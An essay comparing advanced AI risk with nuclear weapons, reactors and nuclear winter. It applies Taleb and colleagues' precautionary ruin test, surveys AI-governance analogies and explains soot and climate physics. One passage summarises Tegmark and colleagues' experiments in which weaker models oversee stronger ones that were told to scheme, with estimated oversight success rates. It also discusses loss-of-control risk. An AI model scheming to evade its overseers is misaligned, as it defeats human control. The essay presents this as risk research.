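# Nuclear weapons and nuclear winter as a comparison for advanced AI

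## The ruin test and the nuclear case it leaves out

Writers on AI risk often compare AI with nuclear weapons. They usually mean advanced AI, which is general-purpose AI that matches or exceeds human experts across most work, including AI research. They tend to conclude that if AI is like nuclear weapons, ordinary product regulation may be too weak and governments may have to ban some kinds of AI.

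That conclusion depends on what sort of danger nuclear weapons pose. One bomb on one city would be a catastrophe for that city and its country. A war with many bombs might also cause nuclear winter, the global cooling and darkening that would follow if soot from burning cities reached the stratosphere. Nuclear winter would harm even countries that had not been attacked. This leaves open whether the harm would be permanent and whether AI could do anything comparable.

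*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) offers a test that keeps these questions apart. It sets out when a society should refuse a technology and when it should merely manage the risks. Nassim Taleb writes on probability and extreme events, and Rupert Read is a philosopher. They wrote the paper with the mathematician Raphael Douady and the complex-systems researchers Joseph Norman and Yaneer Bar-Yam.

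An older version of the precautionary principle, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, held that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Read and Burnham complain in *Risky Business* that this wording makes the principle seem relevant to nearly everything, since full certainty almost never exists. The 2014 version is much narrower and stricter. It applies only where harm could spread through the whole system and be beyond repair. In those cases, nobody should act without near-certainty of safety, and whoever proposes the action bears the burden of proof. In all other cases, people can use ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

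### Why small chances of ruin add up

Ruin is a loss from which a system can never recover. The idea comes from gambling and insurance, but here the system is humanity or civilization. A gambler who has lost nine tenths of a fortune can keep playing and might win it back, but one who has lost everything has nothing left to bet. Mathematicians call that state an absorbing barrier because a process that enters it cannot leave, and extinction is the absorbing barrier for a species.

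Taleb and colleagues measure harm as destruction added up over the time it lasts. Ruin lasts forever, so by that measure its harm is infinite, and even a tiny probability of it outweighs any finite benefit. Treating any loss as infinitely bad is open to serious objections, but Taleb and colleagues' other argument assumes only repeated exposure to the risk, not infinite harm.

Suppose an action carries a probability *p* of ruin each time someone takes it. The chance of surviving once is 1 − *p*. If the chances are independent, the chance of surviving *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, which gives:

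probability of ruin within *n* exposures = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 1 in 10,000, the probability of ruin is about 9.5% after a thousand exposures, about 63% after ten thousand, and more than 99% after fifty thousand. With a larger risk of 1% every year, the probability reaches about 63% in a century. Taleb and colleagues warn against judging each exposure alone, because each one will seem reasonable. They conclude that we should treat any genuine risk of total ruin "as if it were inevitable".

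This result assumes that *p* stays roughly constant. If people learn to make the activity safer fast enough, the total risk can stay small forever. A risk that starts at 1% a year and halves every year adds up to just under 2% over all future time. Even a constant risk can accumulate very slowly. At one in a billion per year, the total would take almost 700 million years to reach 50%. The formula is therefore a good reason not to live indefinitely with a steady, appreciable risk of ruin, but a weaker argument against a brief exposure or one that is falling quickly.

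Taleb and colleagues also compare the argument from past survival to praising Russian roulette because the last pull of the trigger did no harm. A disaster with a 1% chance of happening each year has about a 45% chance of not happening in eighty years, so eighty years without one is only weak evidence that the risk is far smaller.

### Local harm, systemic harm and fat tails

A risk can be deadly without being a risk of ruin for humanity. Local harm stays within a bounded place or group, however severe, while systemic harm spreads through connections until it can reach the whole system. A pedestrian who misjudges the traffic may die, but the mistake does not make other pedestrians step into the road. Kurt Cobb's *Ruin is forever* (Resilience, 2014), a summary of an early draft, gives the example of a fireworks factory, where an explosion may ruin everyone nearby but cannot set off a chain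 reaction around the world.

Taleb and colleagues think analysts can tell which kind of harm they face, without knowing its details or probability, by examining how the parts of the system connect and whether damage could spread through those connections. Analysts can therefore use the test on technologies that nobody has much experience with. The test needs care, because nearly everything on Earth is connected somehow. Cobb pointed out that the 2011 reactor accident at Fukushima had worldwide effects, though they were small in most places. A harm should count as systemic only if it is still serious when it reaches other parts of the system.

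In nature, barriers such as oceans, deserts and mountains usually stop damage from spreading between regions, and even the largest forest fires burn only a small part of the planet. Taleb and colleagues treat mass extinctions as exceptions. They attribute them to rare shocks, such as meteorite impacts and volcanic eruptions, that spread gas, ash and dust around the globe through the atmosphere and oceans. They add that nobody knows how much of the extinction record comes from these shocks and how much from the loss of some species causing the loss of others. The paper is about crops and covers mass extinctions in only a few lines, but smoke from a nuclear war would also spread through the atmosphere.

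The other distinction concerns how the sizes of events vary. Human weight has thin tails. No adult weighs as much as ten average adults, so no one person can dominate the total weight of a crowd. Wealth has a fat tail, so one extreme case can outweigh all the others together. A single person can own more than the poorest two billion. For several independent draws from a fat-tailed distribution, the appendix compares the chance that their sum exceeds some level with the chance that the largest draw alone exceeds it. The ratio of the two chances approaches 1 as the level rises, which means that when the total damage is enormous, it is almost always because one event was enormous.

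Fat tails often come from interdependence. Many small shocks tend to cancel out if they are independent, but they reinforce each other if one failure can trigger another. Taleb and colleagues cite the financial crash of 2008. The data had been calm for two decades while banks grew more entangled, so anyone who estimated the danger from those decades would have missed it.

The two distinctions together give four quadrants:

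| | Local exposure | Systemic exposure |
|---|---|---|
| **Thin tails** | I: safe | II: safe, but calculated risks |
| **Fat tails** | III: safe, with rigorous risk management | IV: the precautionary principle applies |

"Safe" here means safe for the system as a whole. People living near a quadrant III disaster would not use the word.

The table omits irreversibility, but the ruin test should include it. The 2008 crash was both fat-tailed and systemic, yet the world economy recovered. Elsewhere in the paper, Taleb and colleagues require that the consequences can involve "total irreversible ruin". A technology therefore meets the ruin test if its harm can be both systemic and irreversible.

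In a mathematical appendix to their September 2014 draft, Taleb and colleagues extend their analysis from ruin to what they call "near ruin", arguing that it matters whether the world loses 20% or 30% of its forests. Under that extension, a disaster that humanity survives can still call for special caution. But their claim that no benefit can outweigh the risk depends on an absorbing barrier, which the extension does not include. The claim would therefore not cover a war that killed billions but left survivors able to rebuild.

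### The verdicts on reactors and crops

Taleb and colleagues accept nuclear energy only conditionally, though people sometimes remember their paper as clearing nuclear power and condemning modified crops. They argue that a cost-benefit analysis makes sense for nuclear energy because researchers have studied its dangers extensively and the harm from local use would be far less than global. In small quantities, they say, it "may be OK" as long as the threats stay local. In large quantities, they would worry about an unseen risk and invoke the precautionary principle. They don't specify a threshold between small and large, leaving that to direct analysis. They also single out nuclear waste, some of which stays hazardous for hundreds of thousands of years.

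The reason for the condition is that harm can grow faster than its cause. A fall from ten meters injures a person more than ten times as badly as a fall from one. In the same way, a quantity of pollution that does little damage when small may do disproportionate damage when large. Cobb noted that the paper leaves it unclear whether the plant at Fukushima would count as small-scale. Without a threshold, the verdict on reactors is a permission whose limits someone else has to find. (Taleb disclosed a fee for lecturing on risk to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an American industry association, in 2011.)

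Taleb and colleagues set no such condition for genetically modified crops, which they place squarely under the precautionary principle because they see systemic risk even in small amounts. Modified plants can crossbreed with wild ones, and nobody can then separate the two. Farmers also grow the same few varieties over huge areas, so an error in one variety could affect a large part of the food supply at once. In 2014, almost 90% of the corn grown in the United States was genetically modified.

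This verdict on crops was disputed. *Understanding and Identifying Risk*, a set of TU Delft course readings, mentions an academic controversy after publication, and the New England Complex Systems Institute lists a reply by the five authors to a review by Trevor Charles. A reader can reject the verdict and keep the test. But the case shows how little the authors require before they call a harm possible. They explain how modified genes could spread, and they use the nineteenth-century potato famine as a warning about monoculture, but they do not trace a chain of events that ends in ruin for humanity. They treat the lack of near-certainty about safety as enough. A great many technologies would fail the test by that standard, so it matters whether the case against nuclear weapons or AI can meet a higher one.

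Read has been more doubtful about nuclear power than the joint paper. In *Five Parameters*, Hutchinson and Read find a precautionary case against it but don't consider that case decisive, because the risk of utter ruin to civilization or life on Earth is "probably negligible". They still provisionally reject nuclear power, mainly because it leaves waste to thousands of generations who have no say, but also because it depends on open-ended subsidy and concentrates power in a few large companies. Read and Burnham write that the principle could be used to stop "certainly GMOs and possibly nuclear power". Read's position on ruin is close to the joint paper's. Read's doubts mostly concern severe, lasting or unfair harm, which the ruin test leaves to ordinary judgment.

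### From the reactor to the bomb

Taleb and colleagues never classify nuclear weapons in their 2014 paper. The only nuclear technology they discuss in the main text is reactors, and the appendices cover the side effects of medical treatments, the definition of fat tails and the mathematics of fragility. They come closest in a list of 2014 headlines that includes "ongoing posturing in North Korea", which they mention to say that larger risks deserve more attention. Hutchinson and Read come slightly closer when they remark that nuclear power is well suited to militarism. The 2014 paper does not mention AI either.

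The verdict on reactors does not extend to bombs, because the two have little in common beyond their physics. Both release energy through a chain reaction, in which neutrons from one split atom split others. Reactor operators hold the reaction steady for years and draw off the heat, while in a bomb it grows unchecked and ends within about a millionth of a second. Ordinary power-reactor fuel contains too little of the readily split form of uranium to explode like a bomb, so the worst reactor accidents involve fires, steam explosions and the escape of radioactive material.

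Analysts can also count reactor accidents. According to a letter in the journal Inference, the world's reactors had accumulated 16,097 reactor-years of operation by December 2014, with one core-damage accident for every 3,219 reactor-years. At that rate, a fleet of 400 reactors would have such an accident about every eight years. An official American study in 1975 had predicted one core meltdown every 20,000 reactor-years, about a sixth of the observed rate, but people survived the accidents and could correct the estimate. Over many reactor-years, the risk compounds into frequent local accidents rather than near-certain ruin, and each accident damages a region but also teaches engineers something they can use in the next design.

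General nuclear war has no such record. Nuclear weapons have been used in war only in 1945, when the United States dropped two bombs on Japan, which had no nuclear weapons. Unlike a meltdown, which is an accident and does not set off meltdowns in other countries, a nuclear attack is deliberate, or looks deliberate to the people under it, and may well cause them to launch weapons in return.

States have enough nuclear weapons for a very large exchange. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's annual assessment, *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), nine states held an estimated 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use, and 4,012 of those were deployed with missiles and aircraft. Between 2,100 and 2,200 were on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American.

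*Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), which the Federation of American Scientists keeps current, lists about 5,420 warheads for Russia and about 5,042 for the United States. China follows with 620, France with 370, the United Kingdom with 225, India with 190, Pakistan with 170, Israel with 90 and North Korea with 60. Most of these governments disclose almost nothing, so the figures for the smaller arsenals are rough. The total is far below the 1986 peak of about 70,300 and is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired warheads. The number available for use is rising again, by roughly 130 in the year to January 2026, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026). New START, the last treaty limiting Russian and American long-range forces, expired in February 2026.

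If the condition of scale applies to reactors, it ought to apply to these arsenals as well. A single test explosion in a desert is local. A few thousand explosions over cities might not be. If they are not, anyone who calls AI "the new bomb" can borrow the 2014 test to support a much harsher policy than a comparison with reactors would allow. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. Nuclear weapons can cause systemic harm.
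2. That harm can be ruin.
3. Advanced AI shares the features that make this so.
4. Therefore advanced AI falls under the precautionary principle.

The first two steps are claims about climate, food, war and recovery, and evidence about AI cannot settle them. The third step is the easiest to overlook. AI and nuclear weapons may be alike in many ways, such as secrecy, military value or competition between great powers, but the argument requires AI to share whatever would make a nuclear war spread across the world or make its damage permanent. If AI lacks those features, the comparison fails, though AI could still be ruinous in some other way.

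## How AI writers use the bomb and the reactor

AI writers compare AI with both nuclear weapons and power plants. They prefer the bomb when they discuss how much damage AI could do or how rival governments will behave. They turn to reactors more often when they discuss safety rules for companies, and two of the most pessimistic writers on AI use reactors to explain why AI would be hard to control.

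Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 scholarly works that look to nuclear history for lessons about governing AI. Sophia Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, sorted them into four problem areas:

| Problem area | What the works draw on | A typical lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Early development of a powerful technology | The years from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the failed postwar plans for international control | Secrets leak, and rivals reject plans that lock in one country's lead |
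| International security and strategy | Nuclear weapons, arms races and deterrence | Races between closely matched rivals are especially dangerous |
| International institutions and agreements | Arms control treaties and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Inspectors may find computer chips easier to track than software |
| Domestic safety regulation | Nuclear power, along with aviation, medicines and finance | Developers should show in advance that risks stay below a set limit |

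Works on AI strategy draw on nuclear weapons, while works on AI safety regulation draw on nuclear power. That makes sense, since governments planning strategy worry about deliberate acts by rivals, and safety regulators worry about accidents by licensed companies. Hatz describes the safety group as relatively new and quite optimistic about borrowing from proven rules.

Hatz included only works that make a nuclear comparison, so the review cannot show how often AI writers prefer such comparisons to other kinds. It may also undercount comparisons to reactors, because none of the search terms Hatz gives as examples, such as "arms control" and "nonproliferation", is specifically about reactor safety.

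Outside the universities, the bomb seems to be the dominant comparison for AI. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) writes that people have likened AI to more than fifty things and that the comparison with nuclear weapons has "won out". In the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) also treat nuclear weapons as the favorite analogy of AI's leading figures and ask why.

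Gibbons finds the comparison useful because in both cases one person holds a great deal of power. The US president alone can order a nuclear launch, and the head of an AI company can release a model that affects millions of people. But Gibbons also finds the comparison misleading, because nobody releases nuclear weapons to the public, and a launched missile does its damage directly and within about half an hour. A released model does harm later, through the many people who use it, so anyone who pictures AI danger as a launch decision will look for it at the moment of release rather than in how people use the model.

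### How bad it could be

The best-known comparison is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published in May 2023. Hundreds of leading figures in AI signed it, agreeing that the whole world should make it a priority to reduce "the risk of extinction from AI", as it should with pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to entire societies.

The signatories did not all mean the same thing. A few days later, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that AI does not pose a risk of human extinction. He had signed because he saw AI as "in the same bucket" as pandemics and nuclear weapons, a danger that deserves serious effort but not panic. The headlines were all about extinction, and Schneier conceded that he should have paid more attention to the word before signing.

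The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about AI, takes the word literally. MIRI's *The Problem* cites the same statement and goes further, calling human extinction the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like today's understanding.

The result of the ruin test depends on which of these two readings is used. MIRI's claim about AI would still hold even if nuclear war left most people alive, because MIRI does not infer extinction from the comparison. On Schneier's reading, AI ranks with nuclear war because neither is likely to end the species. An argument that AI is ruinous because it is as bad as nuclear war works only if nuclear war is ruinous, and many people who signed the statement may not have believed that it is.

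Others have rated AI as more dangerous than nuclear weapons, including Elon Musk, who called it a "significantly higher risk" (Klyman and Piliero, *AI and the A-bomb*, 2024). By contrast, *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), likens the threat from AI more to nuclear winter than to the sudden blast of nuclear war.

### Rivals and the Manhattan Project

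Many American officials use the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime program that made the first atomic bombs, as a model when they call for building AI faster. Gibbons cites a congressional commission on China that in 2024 recommended a similar program to acquire advanced AI, and Energy Secretary Chris Wright, who in 2025 called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* quotes an Energy Department post that made the same comparison and promised an American victory.

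Opponents of an AI race use the same history. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* argues that a race to superintelligence would leave the United States less secure, much as the nuclear arms race did, and calls this danger the "Manhattan Trap". It also compares the spending. The Manhattan Project cost around $30 billion in today's money, while investors in Stargate, a set of AI data centers, promised between $100 billion and $500 billion.

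Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, asks why people build something they fear, and thinks the making of the atomic bomb may be the only precedent that helps to answer this. In Richard Rhodes's history of the project, Tallarita found the physicists' reasons "eerily similar" to those that AI developers give now. Tallarita's bleak conclusion is that if superintelligence is possible, somebody will very probably build it. Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, distrusts such precedents because they comfort people. The West managed the nuclear arms race and came out of the Cold War well, so anyone who calls AI the next arms race implies that it will end well too.

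Most of the scholars in Hatz's review avoid calling AI competition as a whole an arms race because AI, unlike a weapon, has uses across the whole economy. They still find the dynamics of arms races instructive. One model Hatz describes combines the fears of an arms race with the first-mover advantage of a patent race. In this model, spending more on safety can raise the total risk if it makes a developer confident enough to deploy a less mature system sooner.

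Rivalry can push people to take more risks, as when two companies race to release a dangerous toy, but it does not make the harm systemic or irreversible.

### An atomic agency for AI

Calls for "an IAEA for AI" draw on both the bomb and the reactor, because the IAEA helps countries use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and checks that they do not divert material to weapons. UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an equivalent for AI in 2023, and Hatz found that the IAEA is one of the models scholars discuss most.

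The agency's inspections depend on the fact that nobody can make a nuclear weapon without highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can weigh, seal and count. Klyman and Piliero see a fortunate parallel in the advanced chips that large AI models require. Few countries have enough of them, and the United States and China control more than two thirds of the world's supply.

The parallel weakens after a developer has trained a model. Software can be copied, and the chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. Inspectors can tell a peaceful nuclear program from a military one by whether it enriches uranium to bomb grade, but the same AI model that helps chemists design drugs could help someone else design a nerve agent. For reasons like these, AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* rejects the non-proliferation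 framework altogether, though Hatz argues that a comparison can teach something even where it fails.

Inspectors would be useful even against a danger that killed thousands of people in one country, so support for an IAEA for AI is not evidence that a government thinks AI threatens humanity.

### A trial that cannot be repeated

The nuclear episode closest to the ruin test happened before anyone had built a bomb. In the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the heat of an atomic explosion could set off fusion in the air. In fusion, light atomic nuclei join and release energy. The energy from the first nuclei to fuse might heat their neighbors enough to fuse as well, and the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. There was a similar worry about hydrogen in the oceans.

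Robert Oppenheimer, who was leading the theoretical work, took the problem to Arthur Compton, the Nobel laureate who ran the project's Chicago laboratory. Compton later recalled thinking that accepting Nazi rule would be better than risking "drawing the final curtain on mankind" (quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*). Hans Bethe, another physicist on the project, doubted the idea from the start.

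Teller gave the problem to Emil Konopinski, and the calculations reassured the physicists before the first test, code-named Trinity, in July 1945. Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller's report on the work is dated August 1946, so some writers wrongly suggest that nobody did the calculations until after the bombings.

Air is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei repel one another so strongly that they fuse only at enormous temperatures. At those temperatures, fast electrons also give off radiation that carries energy out of the hot region. Fusion can spread through the air only if it supplies energy faster than the radiation removes it. Konopinski and colleagues made assumptions that favored ignition and still found that losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The margin was narrowest at around 100 billion degrees, where losses were about 1.6 times gains.

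No bomb then under consideration could heat enough air to such a temperature. Even a bomb with a volume of more than 1,000 cubic meters would have failed, because in so large a fireball the electrons would lose further energy by colliding with light, a process called Compton scattering. The three physicists still recommended further work, because the argument was complicated and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

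In a 1991 interview quoted in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*, Bethe said Konopinski had shown ignition to be "incredibly impossible". People at the test site still had the idea in mind. Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the bomb would destroy the world or only New Mexico. James Conant, a senior science administrator who had heard the joke, was so stunned by the length of the flash that he briefly thought the joke had come true.

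The famous figure of three in a million has weaker support than the physics. The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Compton in 1959 and reported that he would have stopped the project if the calculated chance of destroying the Earth had been higher than about three in a million. According to Buck, it was slightly lower. But the 1946 report gives no such probability. It compares gains with losses, and that comparison would have been hard to convert into odds.

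In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark and colleagues named the probability of losing control of superintelligent AI the "Compton constant". They call the story about Compton apocryphal and give the threshold as 3 in 100,000, ten times Buck's figure. They argue that AI developers should also put a number on their risk, and that experts currently disagree sharply about it. They cite Geoffrey Hinton, who thinks loss of control is the likely default, Yann LeCun, who considers the chance negligible, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, whose estimate they give as 10–20%.

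They also extend the constant to repeated risks. If people face the same chance *p* of losing control at regular intervals of length τ, and can never regain it, the time until they have an even chance of having lost it is:

control half-life = τ × ln(½) / ln(1 − *p*)

This calculation uses the compounding of ruin from the 2014 precautionary paper to find a waiting time. At a *p* of 10%, the half-life is between six and seven intervals. At three in a million, it is about 231,000 intervals. Lengthening the interval helps as much as lowering the risk, so a rule that made developers wait twice as long between dangerous steps would double the half-life in years.

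To begin estimating *p*, Tegmark and colleagues had weaker AI models oversee stronger ones in four games, including a debate, a wargame and a search for hidden flaws in code. They measured the gap in ability on the Elo scale from chess, where a 400-point lead makes a player about a ten-to-one favorite. At that gap, they predicted that oversight would succeed 9.4% of the time in the wargame and 51.7% in the debate, even with the best arrangement of overseers they could calculate. A judge in the debate would be right half the time by guessing. The models schemed because the researchers told them to, and Tegmark and colleagues want to repeat the method in more realistic settings before offering values for the Compton constant.

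Konopinski and his colleagues knew which reactions could occur and roughly how fast, so they could show that a whole class of bombs would not ignite the atmosphere without exploding one. AI developers have no comparable theory for a model more capable than any they have tested.

The two risks also accumulate differently. Whether a bomb can ignite the air depends on fixed laws of nature. Once one bomb had failed to do it, a second of the same kind added almost no risk, and later tests up to about two thousand times as powerful as Trinity did not ignite the air either. But each new generation of AI may behave in ways the previous one did not. The safe use of one model is therefore weaker evidence that the next will be safe, and the risk can return with every generation.

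AI writers call the underlying worry the "first critical try". Engineers usually improve a technology by watching it fail, but if the first serious failure kills everyone, their method has to work the first time. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* describes a case where developers can learn from weaker systems, because today's ways of training and testing models keep working up to superintelligence and progress is slow enough. The title refers to a chart by the AI researcher Chris Olah, on which the steam engine represents a fairly easy problem. Writers disagree about whether tests on systems that cannot kill everyone are a good guide to systems that can.

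In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals. NASA's managers had put the risk of a catastrophic failure at 1 in 100,000, while its engineers had put it at about 1 in 100. For AI, Price suggests a very rough upper limit based on commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in ten million flights. That limit is about thirty times stricter than the threshold Buck attributed to Compton.

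Price's principle is about when to investigate a danger, and the 2014 precautionary principle is about when not to act. The Manhattan Project arguably satisfied both on the danger of igniting the atmosphere. If ignition had been possible, an atomic bomb would have met the ruin test at once. The calculations ruled that out, so any case for calling nuclear weapons ruinous now has to rest on what a war would do.

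### Writers who choose the reactor

Writers who compare AI with reactors often focus on licensing. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has suggested an AI version of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American nuclear power plants. Several works in Hatz's review also use the commission as a model. One proposal, "affirmative safety", would require developers to show that certain risks fall below a limit before they go ahead, as modern nuclear regulation does. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) traces the first formal methods of this kind to American nuclear researchers in the Cold War, and argues that AI used in defense should have to meet established risk thresholds like any other safety-critical system.

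A risk threshold that is acceptable for a reactor may be too high for a technology that could end civilization. American regulators have aimed for less than one core-damage accident in 10,000 reactor-years, which people can accept because the harm is local. The same annual chance of losing civilization from a single source would add up to about 1% over a century. AI companies could copy nuclear regulation and still accept far too much risk if their systems could end civilization.

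Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI use the Chernobyl accident of 1986 as a comparison in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, although the bomb might seem a more natural choice for writers who expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone. Chernobyl's operators had disabled safety systems and withdrawn most of the control rods for a test. When they tried to shut the reactor down, a flaw in the rods' design briefly strengthened the reaction, and within seconds the power surged out of control.

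Yudkowsky and Soares explain the physics in *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to the book. Fermi's team built the first reactor in 1942 under the stands of a sports ground in the middle of Chicago. The reactor had no containment building, and young men waiting for their draft notices had stacked much of the graphite and uranium. It still worked safely because Fermi could predict what it would do.

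The important quantity was the multiplication factor, the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. Below 1, the reaction dies away. Fermi raised the factor to 1.0006, let the reaction double every two minutes for 28 minutes, which made it about 16,000 times as strong, and then shut it down. Such slow growth is possible only because a small share of the neutrons, about 0.65%, emerge late. At a factor of about 1.0065, the reaction can grow without these late neutrons, and it can do so too quickly for anyone to intervene. A useful reactor therefore has to run with a factor within about two thirds of a percent of the level at which it becomes uncontrollable.

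Yudkowsky and Soares think that inspectors and rulebooks would not have saved Chicago if nobody had understood the pile, and that AI developers understand their systems far less well than Fermi understood the pile. Even good understanding has gaps. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb thought one form of lithium in it was inert, but it joined the reaction, and the bomb was well over twice as powerful as they expected.

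But Yudkowsky and Soares write that if Fermi had been wrong, America would now have a "Chicago Exclusion Zone" and humanity would have survived. They use the reactor to show that a technology can be unforgiving even when experts understand it well, and they argue separately that a failure with superintelligence would be worse. The comparison alone gives no reason to expect global damage from such a failure.

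The blogger Scott Alexander instead uses reactors as a contrast with AI. He thinks people have often been too afraid of new technology, and that inventing things and sometimes failing has left the world much better off. A reactor accident is a failure that a society can absorb. He makes an exception for AI based on the Kelly criterion, a rule for deciding how much to bet.

Suppose a gambler can repeatedly bet at even odds on a coin that comes up heads 75% of the time. Under the Kelly criterion, the gambler stakes 2 × 0.75 − 1, or half, of their money each time. Staking everything gives a higher average, about 58 times the original sum after ten rounds, but that average comes entirely from the 6% of gamblers who win every toss, and the other 94% have nothing. Alexander thinks most technologies are good bets that risk only part of what we have, while developing a technology that could destroy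 the world risks all of it.

This is close to the distinction Taleb and colleagues draw between local harm and ruin, and it has a similar weakness. AI research consists of thousands of projects, and the Kelly criterion allows a long series of small bets that get larger as they succeed. Alexander's rule forbids only a project that could lose everything by itself. People who think AI failures will stay limited can accept the rule and keep building. They would have to stop only at a system whose failure nobody could contain, and they might not recognize such a system beforehand.

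## How smoke from burning cities could cool the planet

The blast and heat of a nuclear explosion destroy things within a few kilometers, or a few tens of kilometers for the largest weapons. Nuclear winter could do harm much farther away, but it would result from a long chain of events, some of which scientists understand much better than others.

The fullest review of how burning cities could cool the planet is the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which a committee of scientists wrote at the request of the US Congress. Researchers have observed smoke rising through the upper atmosphere and can calculate fairly well how the climate would respond to it, but they know much less about how a modern city would burn.

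### From the explosion to the soot

A nuclear explosion begins with a flash of heat that can ignite things kilometers away. The blast wave arrives moments later and blows out some of the fires, but it also starts new ones and leaves smoldering rubble that can flare up.

Nuclear weapons have burned only two cities, Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The Nagasaki bomb was more powerful, but its fire covered about a quarter of the area of the fire in Hiroshima. The National Academies committee says the likely reasons are hills that shielded parts of Nagasaki from the flash, firebreaks, and less material to burn.

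In a firestorm, such as the one at Hiroshima, many fires merge and their hot air rises in a single column, which draws in wind from all sides. This wind keeps the fire from spreading outward, but almost everything inside burns. Other large fires move across a city as a front. Smoke from a long front mixes with more cool air as it rises, so it does not climb as high as smoke from a compact fire of the same area.

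To estimate the soot, researchers multiply four quantities:

soot = area burned × fuel per unit of area × share of the fuel that burns × soot per unit of fuel burned

The standard example is a war between India and Pakistan in which 100 bombs explode over cities, each with a yield of 15 kilotons, about the same as the Hiroshima bomb. If each bomb burns 13 square kilometers, as in Hiroshima, and every square centimeter of city holds 16 grams of burnable material, the fires have about 208 million metric tons to burn. If all of it burns and 2.4% turns into soot, the war produces 5 million metric tons of soot, or 5 teragrams (Tg). If each square centimeter holds only 1 gram, the total is about 0.3 Tg.

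Of these quantities, only the burned area comes from a real nuclear attack. In 2007, a group led by Brian Toon of the University of Colorado estimated the fuel from population, assuming 11 metric tons of burnable material per person. On that assumption, fifty 15-kiloton bombs on the most crowded parts of one country would produce between 0.85 Tg of soot in Israel and 5.22 Tg in China. The National Academies committee found that data on burnable material in cities, suburbs and industrial areas are poor and that the amounts vary widely around the world. Historical fires may also be a poor guide, because builders now use different materials and nobody knows how well a collapsed concrete building burns.

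### How smoke could stay up for years

The same soot can have a large effect on the climate or almost none, depending on how high it rises. In the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, rain and snow wash smoke out within days or weeks. This layer is about 7 kilometers deep at the poles and up to 18 at the equator. The stratosphere above it is dry, and its air mixes very slowly up and down, so fine particles can remain there for years.

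Smoke rises higher from hotter fires and in moister air. As water vapor in the plume condenses into droplets, it releases heat that can lift the smoke by several more kilometers. The droplets also catch some of the soot and carry it down as rain. Nobody has measured how much soot this would remove after a nuclear attack. The best wartime evidence on height comes from Hamburg, where incendiary bombs caused a firestorm in July 1943. Its plume reached an estimated 9 to 12 kilometers, roughly where the stratosphere begins over northern Germany.

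Smoke that gets this far can rise further on its own. Black soot absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it, which then rises and carries the smoke upward. Satellites recorded this process, called self-lofting, after the Australian wildfires of 2019–2020. Between January and March, smoke rose from an altitude of 14 kilometers to 30, and one patch reached 35. The fires put roughly 1 Tg of smoke into the stratosphere, though estimates run from 0.4 to 2.1 Tg. The National Academies committee calculated that this was about a quarter of all the smoke the fires produced, but the margin of error was almost as large as the estimate.

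The Australian fires confirmed that smoke can loft itself, but the effect was weaker than in most simulations of nuclear war. Most of the smoke stayed below about 22 kilometers. Its rise is consistent with a mixture of about 2.5% black carbon, the dark part of soot, with the rest being lighter organic material. Many nuclear war simulations assume pure black carbon, which heats faster, climbs higher and stays up longer. Burning cities would probably make darker smoke than burning forests, but nobody knows how much darker.

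Leaving out the organic material can understate the danger. Two groups of modelers added 15 Tg of it to 5 Tg of black carbon. The loss of sunlight in the first year grew by about 20% in one simulation and about 75% in the other.

Climate models also disagree about how long the soot would last. After an injection of 5 Tg, the time for the soot in the stratosphere to fall to about 37% of its starting amount ranges from two or three years in one model to about eight in another. Scientists have measured that the same decline takes about two years for particles from volcanic eruptions in the tropics.

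### From dimmer sunlight to colder land

The physics of how soot affects sunlight is well tested, but applying it requires knowing the size, shape and composition of the particles. Equal layers of smoke each remove the same fraction of the light that reaches them. If one layer lets half the light through, two let through a quarter and three an eighth. Additional smoke therefore makes less and less difference as the sky darkens.

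For smaller amounts of soot, the loss of sunlight is nearly proportional to the amount. The National Academies committee compared several models and found that each teragram (Tg) of soot in the stratosphere reduces sunlight at the ground by about 2.7 watts per square meter. In the second year after an injection of 5 Tg, about 3.5 Tg would remain, and the ground would receive about 10 watts per square meter less sunlight, a loss of roughly 5% of the average.

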